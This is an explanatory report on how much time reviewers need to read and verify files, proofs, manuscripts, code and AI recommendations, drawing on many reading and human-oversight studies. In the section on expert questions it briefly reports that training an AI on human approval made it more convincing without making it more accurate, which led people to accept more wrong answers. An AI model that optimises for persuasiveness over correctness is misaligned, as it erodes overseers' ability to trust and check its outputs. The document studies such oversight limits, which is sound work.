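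People probably read more slowly at work than in a laboratory. In one experiment that Brysbaert cites, students took 34 minutes to read a textbook chapter under observation and 69 minutes at home, with no difference in comprehension. Readers' minds also wander, and when researchers interrupted people reading difficult texts, 42% of the time they had been thinking about something else during the last sentence. A caseworker may therefore need to keep a 3,000-word file open for much longer than 12.6 minutes to read all of it.

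The table applies to English. Finnish readers average only 195 words per minute, but a 1,000-word English text is about 764 words long in Finnish, so reading it takes roughly four minutes in either language.

### Skimming

People often skim when they don't have time to read everything. *Text Skimming* (Duggan and Payne, 2009) tested how much they learn that way. Thirty-two students received two magazine articles of just over 3,000 words each, one about hypnosis and the other about attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. They had a little over five minutes per article, too little time to read all of it. Each student skimmed one article and read only the first or second half of the other at normal speed. They then judged 54 statements about each whole article as true or false. Half of the statements were false.

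This is similar to judging a proposal after skimming the file, with the false statements as the wrong proposals. The table gives the results in those terms, so a hit is a false statement that the student rejected. (Duggan and Payne count hits the other way round, as true statements accepted, but d′ is the same.)

| Type of statement | Skimmed: hits | Skimmed: false alarms | Skimmed: d′ | Read half: hits | Read half: false alarms | Read half: d′ |
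|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Important idea | 72% | 17% | 1.67 | 71% | 33% | 1.13 |
| Minor detail | 60% | 30% | 0.92 | 68% | 39% | 0.86 |
| Inference from the text | 69% | 23% | 1.38 | 73% | 32% | 1.21 |

Skimming was clearly better than reading half the article for learning the important ideas, but not for the details or inferences. On the important ideas, skimmers recognised more of the true statements but caught almost no more of the false ones. They were also more inclined to answer "true" in general, a tendency that reappeared in one of the three later experiments but not clearly in the other two. A reviewer who skims might likewise raise fewer false alarms without catching more errors.

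Duggan and Payne did not test anyone who had time to read a whole article, so their results don't show how much the skimmers missed by skimming. They cite a 1982 study by Masson in which people who read short stories at normal speed had a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.2 for important statements and 1.8 for unimportant ones. Sensitivity fell by similar amounts for both as people read faster. Duggan and Payne's skimmers scored lower, at 1.67 and 0.92, but the texts and questions were different, so the comparison is only rough.

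In a second experiment, an eye tracker showed that skimmers spent more time per word on the first half of each paragraph than on the second. They also spent longer on paragraphs near the top of a page, and on earlier pages. Duggan and Payne think that skimmers leave a paragraph when it stops giving them enough new information. This is a sensible way to learn what an article is about, since writers tend to put the main points first, but someone reviewing a benefit decision this way could miss a decisive exception at the end of a paragraph on page 9.

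### Scanning for a known item

Scanning means looking for a particular word or item without trying to understand the rest. The eyes make longer jumps and shorter pauses than in reading, and the length of a pause depends less on how common the word is. This suggests that people are recognising how words look more than processing what they mean. The reading researcher Ronald Carver estimated that people scan at about 650 words per minute and skim at 450. Brysbaert found good evidence that scanning differs from reading, but suspects that skimming may just be a mixture of the two.

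At 650 words per minute, a caseworker would take at most 4.6 minutes to scan a 3,000-word file for a date of birth, and half that on average if the date could be anywhere. To be sure that a required document is missing, they would have to scan the whole file. Scanning also works only if the caseworker knows what to look for. Someone looking for a date of birth could miss a mention of a second job.

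### When a reviewer needs to read less, or more

Suppose a claim must arrive within 30 days and the two relevant dates are always in the top corner of a 1,000-word form. Reading the whole form takes just over four minutes, but a caseworker who knows the layout can compare the dates in about five seconds. If a fifth of wrong decisions are mistakes about the deadline, and the caseworker catches all of them without raising any false alarms, the five-second review has a hit rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of zero, so it adds information. It would add none if all the errors concerned the applicant's income, which appears further down the form.

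A reviewer may also have read the file already. A supervisor who spent half an hour on a case on Monday may be able to give a well-informed approval in ten seconds on Tuesday, because they need to read only the decision and anything that has changed. But having read the file once doesn't guarantee that they remember every detail. People who expect to have to recall a text reread parts of it, which lowers their overall speed to about 100 words per minute or less. At that rate, a 3,000-word file takes at least half an hour.

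Reading a summary instead of the file saves the most time. Brysbaert jokes that anyone who reads the 196-word abstract of his 35,000-word article in 50 seconds is "reading" 42,000 words per minute. A caseworker who reads a 200-word summary can catch a decision that contradicts it. But if the summary gives the wrong income and the decision is based on that figure, the caseworker can find the mistake only by checking the original payslip.

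People reading in a second language need more time. Fairly proficient Dutch speakers read a novel 17% more slowly in English than in Dutch, which would raise the time for a 3,000-word file from 12.6 minutes to about 15. Less proficient readers can be far slower. Among Japanese university students reading easy English passages, those who answered more than three-quarters of the questions correctly read 139 words per minute, while the others read 61. At those speeds the file would take 22 or 49 minutes. Second-language readers are also less able to speed up without losing comprehension, since those in Schwalm's experiments understood significantly less after even moderate increases in speed.

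The minimum reading time therefore depends on the length of the passages that could reveal an error, rather than the length of the file. If an error could be anywhere, the reviewer has to read everything to be able to catch it. The rate of 238 words per minute accounts only for understanding the text, and checking whether it is correct takes longer. For a decision that depends on 500 words, 126 seconds is enough to read the relevant text only if the caseworker already knows where it is.

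## Why verifying an argument takes longer than reading it

A caseworker who reads 500 words in 126 seconds will understand the text but may not know whether it is correct. Verifying it means checking its claims and steps, while someone who reads only to understand can take most of them on trust. In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock (2012) explain that people who want to understand a proof at least begin by assuming that it is valid, because of who wrote it or where it appeared, but people who want to verify it can't assume that.

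### A flawed proof that reads well

Inglis and Alcock's experiment included a short proof that there are infinitely many primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, such as 5, 13 and 17. In slightly different words, it goes like this:

1. Suppose there are only finitely many such primes, and list them all.
2. Multiply all the primes on the list together and add 4. Call the result *a*.
3. Dividing *a* by 4 leaves a remainder of 1.
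4. Any number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that does so too.
5. No prime on the list divides *a*, because each of them divides the product but not the 4.
6. So *a* has no prime factor that leaves a remainder of 1, which contradicts step 4. There must be infinitely many such primes after all.

The original has about 130 words, which take 33 seconds to read at the average speed of 238 words per minute. The argument reads smoothly and its conclusion is true, but step 4 is false. The number 9 is a counterexample, because it leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, but its only prime factor, 3, leaves a remainder of 3. The proof fails because *a* can equal 9. If 5 were the only prime on the list, for example, *a* would be 5 + 4.

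Step 4 is easy to believe because a very similar statement is true. Any number that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that also does, and mathematicians use this fact to prove that there are infinitely many primes of that kind. Someone who half remembers that proof may find step 4 familiar.

A reader who tries step 4 on 5, 9 and 13 will find the mistake within seconds, but one who never tries it could read the proof several times without noticing anything wrong. Of the 18 undergraduates in the experiment, 8 accepted the proof.

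### What a verifier has to do

A reader must follow each step to catch the mistake above, but verification also involves checking what isn't written down. Proofs and other arguments leave out reasons that the author considers obvious. Step 3, for instance, depends on the unstated fact that the product of numbers that leave a remainder of 1 also leaves a remainder of 1. According to Inglis and Alcock, a reader must notice that a step needs a reason, work out which reason the author had in mind, and judge whether it holds.

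Judging a reason can be fairly quick once someone has identified it. *From Sorry to QED* (2026) describes MathEye, a program that turns the gaps in a proof into yes-or-no questions. On 30 theorems from graduate-level exams, mathematics students answered a median of five questions per theorem in a median total of 184 seconds, with each question taking about half a minute on average. Someone who checks an ordinary proof has to find the gaps first.

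The work of comparing distant parts of a text can grow faster than the text itself. A file with 20 statements contains 190 pairs that might contradict each other, and a file with 40 contains 780. Doubling the file doubles the reading time but roughly quadruples the number of possible contradictions. Nobody compares every pair, and an experienced caseworker knows which ones matter, such as the income on the form and the income on the payslip.

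Contradictions can sit in a record for a long time without anyone acting on them. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs in which teams of AI agents had attempted long tasks. The original error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the evidence. (An AI model classified the runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain.)

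When a claim depends on outside facts, its length is a poor guide to how long it takes to check. *Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) points out that a brief AI answer may contain an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a longer one on familiar material may be easy to assess. For example, "The applicant left this job in March" takes about two seconds to read, but confirming it might take a phone call to the employer and a two-day wait for a reply.

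Finally, a verifier has to notice what the text leaves out. Nothing on the page points to a missing document or an unreported side effect, so the verifier needs to know beforehand what the text should contain. Peer reviewers of medical trials found only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in one set of papers, according to *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature*.

### Proofs: the same time, very different verdicts

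Inglis and Alcock tracked the eyes of 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates as they judged six short proofs, with no time limit. Three of the proofs contained clear mistakes. Earlier researchers had used a fourth as an example of a valid proof. The times below are calculated from how long people looked at formulas and what share of their total time that was.

| | Mathematicians | Undergraduates |
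|---|---|---|
| Rejected the three clearly wrong proofs | 36 of 36 verdicts (100%) | 26 of 54 verdicts (48%) |
| Rejected the supposedly valid proof | 5 of 12 (42%) | 7 of 18 (39%) |
| Average time per proof | about 129 seconds | about 112 seconds |

The undergraduates took nearly as long as the mathematicians, but their verdicts contained very little information. Their sensitivity (d′) was about 0.2, compared with 2.4 for the mathematicians. These values are rough because the false-alarm rates come from a single proof, and Inglis and Alcock think its validity is debatable. One mathematician rejected the proof because it had most of the ingredients but in the wrong order.

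The undergraduates spent 55% of their time looking at formulas, compared with 45% for the mathematicians. The mathematicians' eyes moved between lines about 50% more often, mostly back and forth between neighbouring lines. In the proof about primes, they moved between lines more often where a line needed an unstated reason, and this difference was larger for them than for the undergraduates. They were probably looking for the missing reasons.

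The mathematicians took about 129 seconds per proof, roughly four times as long as most people need to read 130 words of ordinary prose. They would have spent some of the extra time on the formulas even if nobody had asked them to check anything. *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension* (Panse, Alcock and Inglis, 2018) compared people who were checking a proof with people who were trying to understand it, and found negligible differences in how they read. This is evidence against a sharp division between reading and verification, at least for short proofs. Understanding a proof may require working out why each line follows from the ones before. A benefit decision is different, because a caseworker can understand the claim that an applicant earns £900 a month without knowing whether it is true.

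Mathematicians also disagree about what counts as a valid proof, and more time might not resolve this. *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues, 2013) reports substantial disagreement among 109 mathematicians about one calculus argument. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. However, *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof* (Weber and Czocher, 2019) reports a strong consensus about typical proofs among 94 mathematicians who were shown five arguments. They disagreed about unusual arguments that relied on a picture or a computer.

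Research papers take much longer to read than these short proofs. In *Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics* (Inglis and Alcock, 2018), ten mathematicians each read a paper of 4 to 53 pages from their own field, as if to summarise it for a database. They took between 17 and 65 minutes, and they were reading only to understand the paper. One got stuck on the introduction and made little progress after the first few pages. Most mathematicians report that they skim a proof before reading it closely, but none of the ten did so. Inglis and Alcock suggest that the whole reading might be what mathematicians mean by a skim.

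*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) says that journal referees often check less than outsiders imagine. Editors of leading mathematics journals have told interviewers that they first collect quick opinions on whether a paper is important. Checking the proof comes later, takes a long time and does not guarantee that the paper is correct. For example, in 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. The proof consisted of about 250 pages and three gigabytes of computation. After years of work, the referees reportedly said they were 99% certain it was correct but could not check all the computations.

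### Manuscripts: catching a third of the errors

Medical journals have tested their reviewers by planting errors in a manuscript and counting how many each reviewer catches. In 1998, Fiona Godlee and colleagues at the *BMJ* sent reviewers a paper with eight deliberate weaknesses. The 221 reviewers who returned a report mentioned two of them on average.

Sara Schroter and colleagues ran a larger test in 2008, with nine major and five minor errors in each of three papers. They approached 607 reviewers, according to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that between 418 and 522 of them reviewed each paper and caught an average of 2.6 to 3.0 of the nine major errors, or 29–33%.

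Reviewers may have noticed more flaws than they reported, because someone who finds one fatal flaw has enough reason to reject a paper and might not list the others. These tests also counted only hits, not false alarms, so we can't calculate d′.

If each reviewer independently had a 30% chance of catching any given error, two would catch 51% of the errors and three would catch 66%. The actual gain from adding reviewers is probably smaller, because some errors are harder to notice than others and reviewers will tend to miss the same ones.

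In another 1998 study, Nick Black and colleagues rated reviews written for the *BMJ*. Reviewers who spent longer wrote better reviews, up to about three hours, but reviews that took more time than that were no better. The reviewers chose how long to spend, however, so, as with the comparison of fast and slow radiologists, the extra time may not be what made the reviews better.

Reviewers miss even errors they could catch using only the paper's text. *The present and future of peer review* cites research that found 18% of statistical results in psychology journals were incorrectly reported. A reviewer can often detect such a mistake by recalculating one number from others in the same sentence. The share of mistakes that reviewers miss can't be calculated from this figure, because nobody knows how many they caught before publication, but it suggests that few reviewers do the recalculation.

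### Code: a few lines per minute

Software engineers measure review speed in lines of code per hour. In a 2009 study, Chris Kemerer and Mark Paulk analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, from a training course in which programmers recorded their time and every defect they found. The programmers reviewed their own work before testing it, and defects found later gave an estimate of how many they had missed. Slower reviews caught a larger share of the defects, even after Kemerer and Paulk adjusted for each programmer's ability. Programmers who reviewed 200 lines per hour or fewer caught more than half of the defects.

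At 200 lines per hour, a reviewer spends 18 seconds on each line and covers seven lines in 126 seconds.

The software company SmartBear found a similar result in professional work. Its 2006 study covered about 2,500 reviews of 3.2 million lines of code at Cisco. When reviewers went faster than about 450 lines per hour, they usually found fewer defects per line than average.

The Cisco result is weaker evidence because nobody knew how many defects the code contained. Reviewers may have gone quickly through simple code that had few defects. The number of lines also affects both measurements. If a programmer submits a thousand lines of routine code with one defect, the review will look fast and the defect rate low, whatever the reviewer does. Kemerer and Paulk's study avoids this second problem by measuring the share of defects caught, but its programmers also chose their own speed and were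 checking code they had just written.

### Expert questions and AI answers

Verification can take longer still when the reviewer lacks the necessary expertise. David Rein and colleagues gave an early demonstration of this in 2023 with GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Skilled people from other fields, with free use of the web, spent more than half an hour per question on average and got 34% right, compared with 25% for guessing. Experts in the right field got 65%. AI systems have since overtaken the experts, but the non-experts' result still shows how little half an hour of searching can achieve without the right background.

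A year later, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people between 3 and 10 minutes to judge an AI's answers about a long text or its attempts at a programming problem. Training on human approval made the AI more convincing but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the texts and 18 for the programs. A review time that was long enough for one version of a model may therefore be too short for the next, even if both make the same number of mistakes.

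In 2025, Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions meant to be harder than GPQA, showed how difficult it is to check even official answers that experts have written and other experts have reviewed. The research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers to the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. It also noted that reviewers did not have to verify an answer's reasoning fully if that would take more than five minutes. The exam's creators later put the share of disputed answers in these subjects at about 18%.

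By late 2026, AI systems were producing research faster than specialists could check it. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard reports in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that three had been retracted by mid-November because of a sign error. A wrong plus or minus sign takes a fraction of a second to read, but a reader may need to redo the whole calculation to notice that it is wrong.

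### Why slower judgments may be better

*Interrupting the Chain* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, August 2026) reports an experiment in which 504 people made 2,438 judgments about whether news items were real or fake. The median judgment took 34 seconds. People were right 67.3% of the time when they took 34 seconds or less and 74.1% when they took longer.

This doesn't prove that the extra time helped, because the participants decided how long to take. Suppose one group is right 80% of the time and another 60%, however long they spend. If the better group makes 70% of the slow judgments and 36% of the fast ones, slow judgments will be right 74% of the time and fast ones 67%. That matches the result almost exactly, even though taking longer makes no one more accurate.

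Differences between the news items could also produce the gap, since a longer item takes longer to read and may contain more clues. Fatigue is another possible cause. Accuracy at spotting fake news fell from 71.2% in people's first ten judgments to 60.9% in their 21st to 30th. If people also sped up as they went along, most of their slow judgments would have come early, when they were fresh.

Loth and colleagues call the comparison descriptive and did not run a test that takes account of several judgments coming from the same person.

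If about half of the items were fake, the fast judgments' accuracy of 67.3% is still well above chance, so people could get some information from a news item in 34 seconds or less. Most of them probably relied on tone and plausibility, since half a minute leaves little time to look anything up.

### What a machine-checked proof changes

A proof assistant is a program in which people can write a proof precisely enough for a computer to check every step. The computer rejects any step that doesn't follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, so the proof can't leave out any reasons. Lean is the most prominent proof assistant in recent work.

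Fukui, a psychiatrist who does mathematics in his spare time, submitted a proof of a well-known problem about magic squares to a journal, which rejected it. The reviewer had not looked for an error, explaining that claimed proofs of this problem almost always contain a subtle mistake and that few experts would agree to search for it. That was a reasonable way to save time, but a correct proof would also have been rejected, so the rejection added no information about this one. The reviewer advised Fukui to write the proof in Lean. When he did, he had to state separately a claim that his manuscript had passed over, and he realised he had never proved it.

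On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with the AI model Claude, and it has 17,374,215 lines. At 200 lines per hour, a person would need about 87,000 hours to review it, or almost 50 years of full-time work. One independent checking program took 27 minutes and 42 seconds, according to Sutherland (2026) in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

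The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. It lists four things that people had confirmed:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis says what mathematicians mean by it.
2. The code compiles without errors.
3. The code proves exactly that statement.
4. Several independent checking programs accept the proof.

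Computers can do all of this except the first item. A program can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but people have to decide whether it is the right statement. For example, Lean would accept a proof that every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square. The statement is true only because there are no such primes, so proving it reveals nothing interesting about square numbers. A formal version of a famous conjecture could similarly contain an assumption that nothing satisfies, or a definition that differs slightly from the usual one.

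For the Riemann hypothesis, people had done this work before the proof existed. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, published a formal statement of the hypothesis sixteen months before the proof, as part of Lean's public mathematics library. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement, and nobody could have adjusted it to suit Alpöge's proof. The claim is also tiny compared with the proof. According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap*, two of the 175,187 files contain all of it, although a reader also has to trust or check the library's definitions.

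Without this check, "verified in Lean" can be misleading. Xena reports that of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper announces a proof of a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is one of the paper's lesser results. That code would pass a computer check, so only someone who compares it with the paper would notice that the proof of the conjecture is missing.

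The checking program can also contain mistakes. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes bugs that Lean's developers dealt with in their checker in August 2026. Lean now comes with four additional checkers, including one whose checking method has a formal proof of consistency. An error would have to get past all of them, which is much less likely than getting past one.

Fukui argues that the human part of reviewing a proof has therefore moved to choosing the statement beforehand and understanding the argument afterwards. Understanding can take far longer than verification. The proof Alpöge released took about a day to verify, but reading it will take much longer. When he released it, he had not yet mastered the surrounding mathematics, and no one had written out the full argument for human readers.

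Few other reviews can be divided this neatly. A benefits office could write its eligibility rules as code and have a computer check in a fraction of a second that a decision follows from the recorded income, age and address. A caseworker would still have to confirm once, for all 200 files, that the code matches the law, and confirm separately for each file that the recorded income is the applicant's real income.

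## Judging a recommendation when time is short

A caseworker can review a computer's benefit decision by working out the award from the file before seeing the computer's answer, then comparing the two. Or they can start from the computer's answer and look for a reason to reject it, which is usually quicker.

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes a while, but anyone with a calculator can confirm in seconds that 89 × 97 equals 8,633. Nothing about an award of £412 a month shows whether it is right. Checking it properly means redoing most of the calculation, so a caseworker who takes much less time than the full calculation would need has probably skipped part of the check.

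Seeing the computer's answer first can also make the caseworker's verdict less independent. Suppose there are two possible answers, the computer is right 90% of the time, the caseworker working alone is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on 74% of files, and 97% of those shared answers will be right. Now suppose the caseworker copies the computer's answer on a random half of the files. They will agree on 87% of files, but only 93% of the shared answers will be right. Copying halves the caseworker's work, but the caseworker's agreement then raises the chance that the computer is right by only three percentage points instead of seven.

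Starting from a draft can save a lot of time in medicine. *AI-interpreted echocardiograms comparable to human reports, may halve reading time* (Buzby, 2026) describes a trial in which cardiologists reviewed draft reports on heart ultrasounds. The AI's interpretations were no worse than human ones by the trial's standard, and the cardiologists could not tell which drafts came from the AI. But as with scans that an AI has marked, some of the time saved may come from looking less closely at the images.

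### Less time, more weight on the advice

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) treats excessive trust in AI as a form of anchoring. People start from the AI's answer and adjust away from it, and they may run out of time before they have adjusted enough. In its experiment, people had varying amounts of time to predict students' performance with an AI's help. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) reports that people with more time relied more on their own knowledge and less on the AI's answer. This suggests that extra time let them bring in more evidence. But they could also have rejected more of the AI's right answers, so the result alone doesn't show that sensitivity (d′) rose.

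Experts show the same tendency. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. They did this once alone and again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. Half of the images in each session had a time limit.

A simple way to describe the result is as a weighted average:

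final estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × AI's estimate

A w of 0 means ignoring the AI and a w of 1 means copying it. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier research in which people moved only about 30% of the way towards advice on average. The pathologists in their study gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own. The AI's weight rose under the time limit but stayed slightly below the weight they gave their own estimates.

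Some of that shift may be sensible. If both estimates are right on average and their errors are unrelated, the best w is the variance of the person's errors divided by the sum of the two variances. If the estimates are equally accurate, the best w is one half. If hurrying then doubles the variance of the pathologist's errors, it rises to two thirds. The hurried pathologist is right to give the AI more weight, but the final estimate then contains less of what the pathologist saw.

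The AI sometimes talked the pathologists out of a right answer. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the level needed for one kind of DNA test. In about 7% of assisted estimates, a pathologist who had been right alone followed a wrong AI to the wrong side. That percentage includes all the cases where the AI was right and couldn't mislead anyone. If the AI was on the wrong side a fifth of the time, for example, it misled the pathologist in 35% of those cases. (Some pathologists might have crossed the line on a second attempt even without the AI, since these estimates vary a lot.)

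The time limit did not make such reversals more frequent, but it left the misled pathologists' estimates further from the truth. The pathologists in the experiment gave percentages instead of accepting or rejecting the AI's answer, so it can't separate sensitivity from the criterion. They gave the AI more weight under the time limit, which is evidence that they added less information of their own.

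### What the timers changed

Swaroop and colleagues ran a larger test with 316 members of the public, who had 20 minutes to solve as many logic puzzles as they could. Each puzzle described a sick alien's symptoms and a set of rules for choosing its medicine. The best medicine scored 1 and the second-best scored 0.5. The AI recommended a medicine and gave a short reason. It recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants saw two timers, one for the whole session and one that counted down from a recommended 60 seconds per puzzle. When the second timer ran out, it turned red and went into negative numbers, but nothing else happened.

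| | No timers: score | No timers: seconds per puzzle | No timers: flawed advice rejected | Timers: score | Timers: seconds per puzzle | Timers: flawed advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 86 | – | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| AI's advice shown first | 0.77 | 76 | 59% | 0.74 | 41 | 41% |
| Person answers first, then sees advice | 0.79 | 79 | 64% | 0.76 | 55 | 56% |

("Flawed" advice includes both wrong and second-best medicines.)

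When the advice came first, the timers nearly halved the time per puzzle and cut the hit rate from 59% to 41%. The average score barely fell, because most of the advice was good.

Accepting every recommendation would have scored 0.70. People who saw the advice first scored about 0.07 higher than that in 76 seconds without the timers, and 0.04 higher in 41 seconds with them. The gain per minute is roughly the same, but the differences are so small that this comparison is only approximate.

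The timers clearly moved the criterion towards acceptance, but their effect on sensitivity could be anything from nothing to a moderate loss. Swaroop and colleagues do not give the false-alarm rate, but we can estimate it from the scores. If people who rejected flawed advice scored 0.8 on average with their own answers, with or without timers, the false-alarm rate was about 10% without timers and 8% with them, and d′ fell from 1.5 to about 1.2. But people without AI scored much worse under the timers, so the answers that replaced flawed advice probably got worse too. If those answers scored 0.65 on average under the timers, the false-alarm rate with timers was about 4% and d′ was still 1.5. Both estimates assume that people accepted wrong and second-best advice equally often, and scored nothing when they rejected the best medicine.

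In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timers on and off every five minutes. People who had worked against the timers once stayed fast after the timers were switched off. A reviewer who has cleared a backlog at two minutes per file may likewise keep that pace when there are ten minutes for each.

Time pressure doesn't always make people rely more on an AI. Swaroop and colleagues describe experiments by Cao and colleagues in 2023, in which people answered first, saw the AI's advice and could then change their minds. Shortening the time before the first answer had no consistent effect on how much people relied on the AI, but shortening the time to reconsider usually made them rely on it less. One plausible explanation is that hurried people tend to keep the existing answer, much as a starting point close to one threshold decides more verdicts under a short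 deadline. This would favour whoever answered first, the AI or the person, without making people better at telling which is right.

### Does it help to judge first?

Making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's is a popular way to reduce excessive trust in it. In the puzzle experiment, this made little difference without timers. With timers, people who answered first rejected 56% of flawed advice, compared with 41% for those who saw the advice first, but they took 14 seconds longer per puzzle and scored about the same.

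The benefit of answering before seeing the advice may depend on the person. Swaroop and colleagues split participants into two groups by how often they accepted flawed advice. On hard puzzles under time pressure, the more trusting group scored 55% when the advice came first and 70% when they answered first. The other group did about as well either way and was faster when the advice came first. This analysis was exploratory, and sorting people by how often they accept bad advice makes it likely that one group will look better. However, people who accepted a lot of flawed advice in the first half of the session tended to do the same in the second, so an organisation might be able to identify who would benefit.

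In a trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, an AI helped 48 physicians classify heart sounds while the researchers lowered its reliability in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% of them volunteered that the system had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly. Neely (2026) summarises the trial in *A human in the loop is not a control*.

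When the AI was right 90% of the time, the physicians would have scored 90% by accepting all its answers. They scored 81%, so they must have rejected at least a tenth of its right answers. When the AI was always wrong, they could answer correctly only by overruling it, so they rejected at least 58% of its wrong answers. They were evidently still judging the sounds for themselves, even though most had not noticed that the AI was failing.

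We can't calculate d′ for the last block because it contained no right answers for the physicians to reject by mistake. The researchers also deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues in that block, which may have made the physicians' own judgments worse, so we can't attribute all of the fall in accuracy to trust in the AI.

One group of physicians formed their own view before they saw the AI's answer. This did not improve their performance, and in the last block they got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With so few physicians, the gap could be partly due to chance. But the physicians who judged first could have kept their own answers, so a score of 52% means that their first answers were often wrong, that they gave up right ones, or both. Judging first gives a physician something to compare with the AI's answer, but no new evidence about which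 is correct.

Neely points out that the trial also had limits. It tested a single skill, 38% of the participants were still in training, and the AI failed far more abruptly than most systems do in practice. Few people noticed the decline, which fits with what *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports, that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

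Thinking first may help more when it prepares people for later checks. In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) had 398 people write an essay from four source summaries and then, without AI, look for errors in eight AI-written passages about the same sources. In one group, the AI wrote no essay text until the participant had stated a position and a supporting argument. This group spent longer on the essay than people with an ordinary chatbot but checked the passages faster, and their total time was about the same.

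A control group waited equally long for the AI to start writing, regardless of what they did during the wait. They identified flawed passages about as accurately but more slowly, so the wait alone probably does not explain the faster checking. The comparison is weaker because the researchers recruited the control group later instead of assigning people to it at random. The time spent thinking beforehand still counts toward the total time of the faster check.

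Su and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Zhi and colleagues in which early access to AI helped people's critical thinking when time was short, but could harm it when they had enough time. When people have too little time to form a useful first opinion, requiring one uses up seconds they could have spent on the evidence.

### Aids that find the evidence

Another remedy is to give reviewers more evidence per minute. Research attorneys at the Superior Court of Los Angeles spend an average of four minutes on each request for a default judgment, a ruling against someone who hasn't responded to a lawsuit. In that time they are supposed to verify more than a dozen legal requirements in about 55 pages of documents. For *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), a team that included lawyers audited 92 such requests from debt buyers.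 Six had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment, and the court had granted all six.

The team built an assistant that says whether each requirement is satisfied and links to the passages it relied on. Sixty-six law students reviewed 12 cases each, with or without the assistant, and had up to ten minutes per case. Students with the assistant were on average 5.3 percentage points more accurate per requirement (a 6.0% relative gain) and spent 12.8 seconds less on each one (a 25.9% reduction).

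Worledge and colleagues report both correct approvals and correct rejections, so we can calculate d′. Here the proposal is the debt buyer's request, and a hit means that the student rejects a defective request.

| What the defect should lead to | Defects | Alone: hits | Alone: false alarms | Alone: d′ | With assistant: hits | With assistant: false alarms | With assistant: d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
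| Rejection of the request | 11 | 73% | 18% | 1.5 | 82% | 9% | 2.3 |
| A smaller judgment | 18 | 61% | 7% | 1.8 | 94% | 9% | 2.9 |
| An amended complaint | 44 | 86% | 31% | 1.6 | 89% | 18% | 2.1 |

Sensitivity rose for all three kinds of defect, although the first two rows depend on very few cases. The aided students did not simply become stricter or more lenient. The design may have exaggerated the benefit, because the website marked every unfinished requirement as satisfied when the ten minutes ran out. Anyone who worked too slowly therefore accepted some defects automatically.

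A higher d′ for the court filings also doesn't prove that the students checked the assistant's answers. The assistant alone was about as accurate as the students who used it, so copying its answers would have raised their d′ too. The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, which is better evidence that they checked, but they still accepted some errors that unaided students had avoided. Students with the assistant slightly outperformed it on six of the seven requirements, but the differences could be due to chance.

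The assistant saved students 30–34% of the time on four requirements that involved searching several pages for a specific fact, such as the date of the last payment. It saved 18% on the chain of title, where students had to decide whether the documents proved each sale of the debt, and that difference could be chance. The savings may have been smaller there because a link to the right page shortens the search, but the student still has to read the page and decide what it proves.

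Finding facts faster is useful only if reviewers then use them. Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues (2026), in *VERA*, tested a dashboard that organises the results of safety and reliability tests on AI models for staff at a bank. Ten people took an average of 30 seconds to answer a factual question with the dashboard and 56 seconds with the raw files. Everyone used the two in the same order, so practice may have affected the times. The questions tested only whether people could read the results, which is the first step in deciding whether to approve a model.

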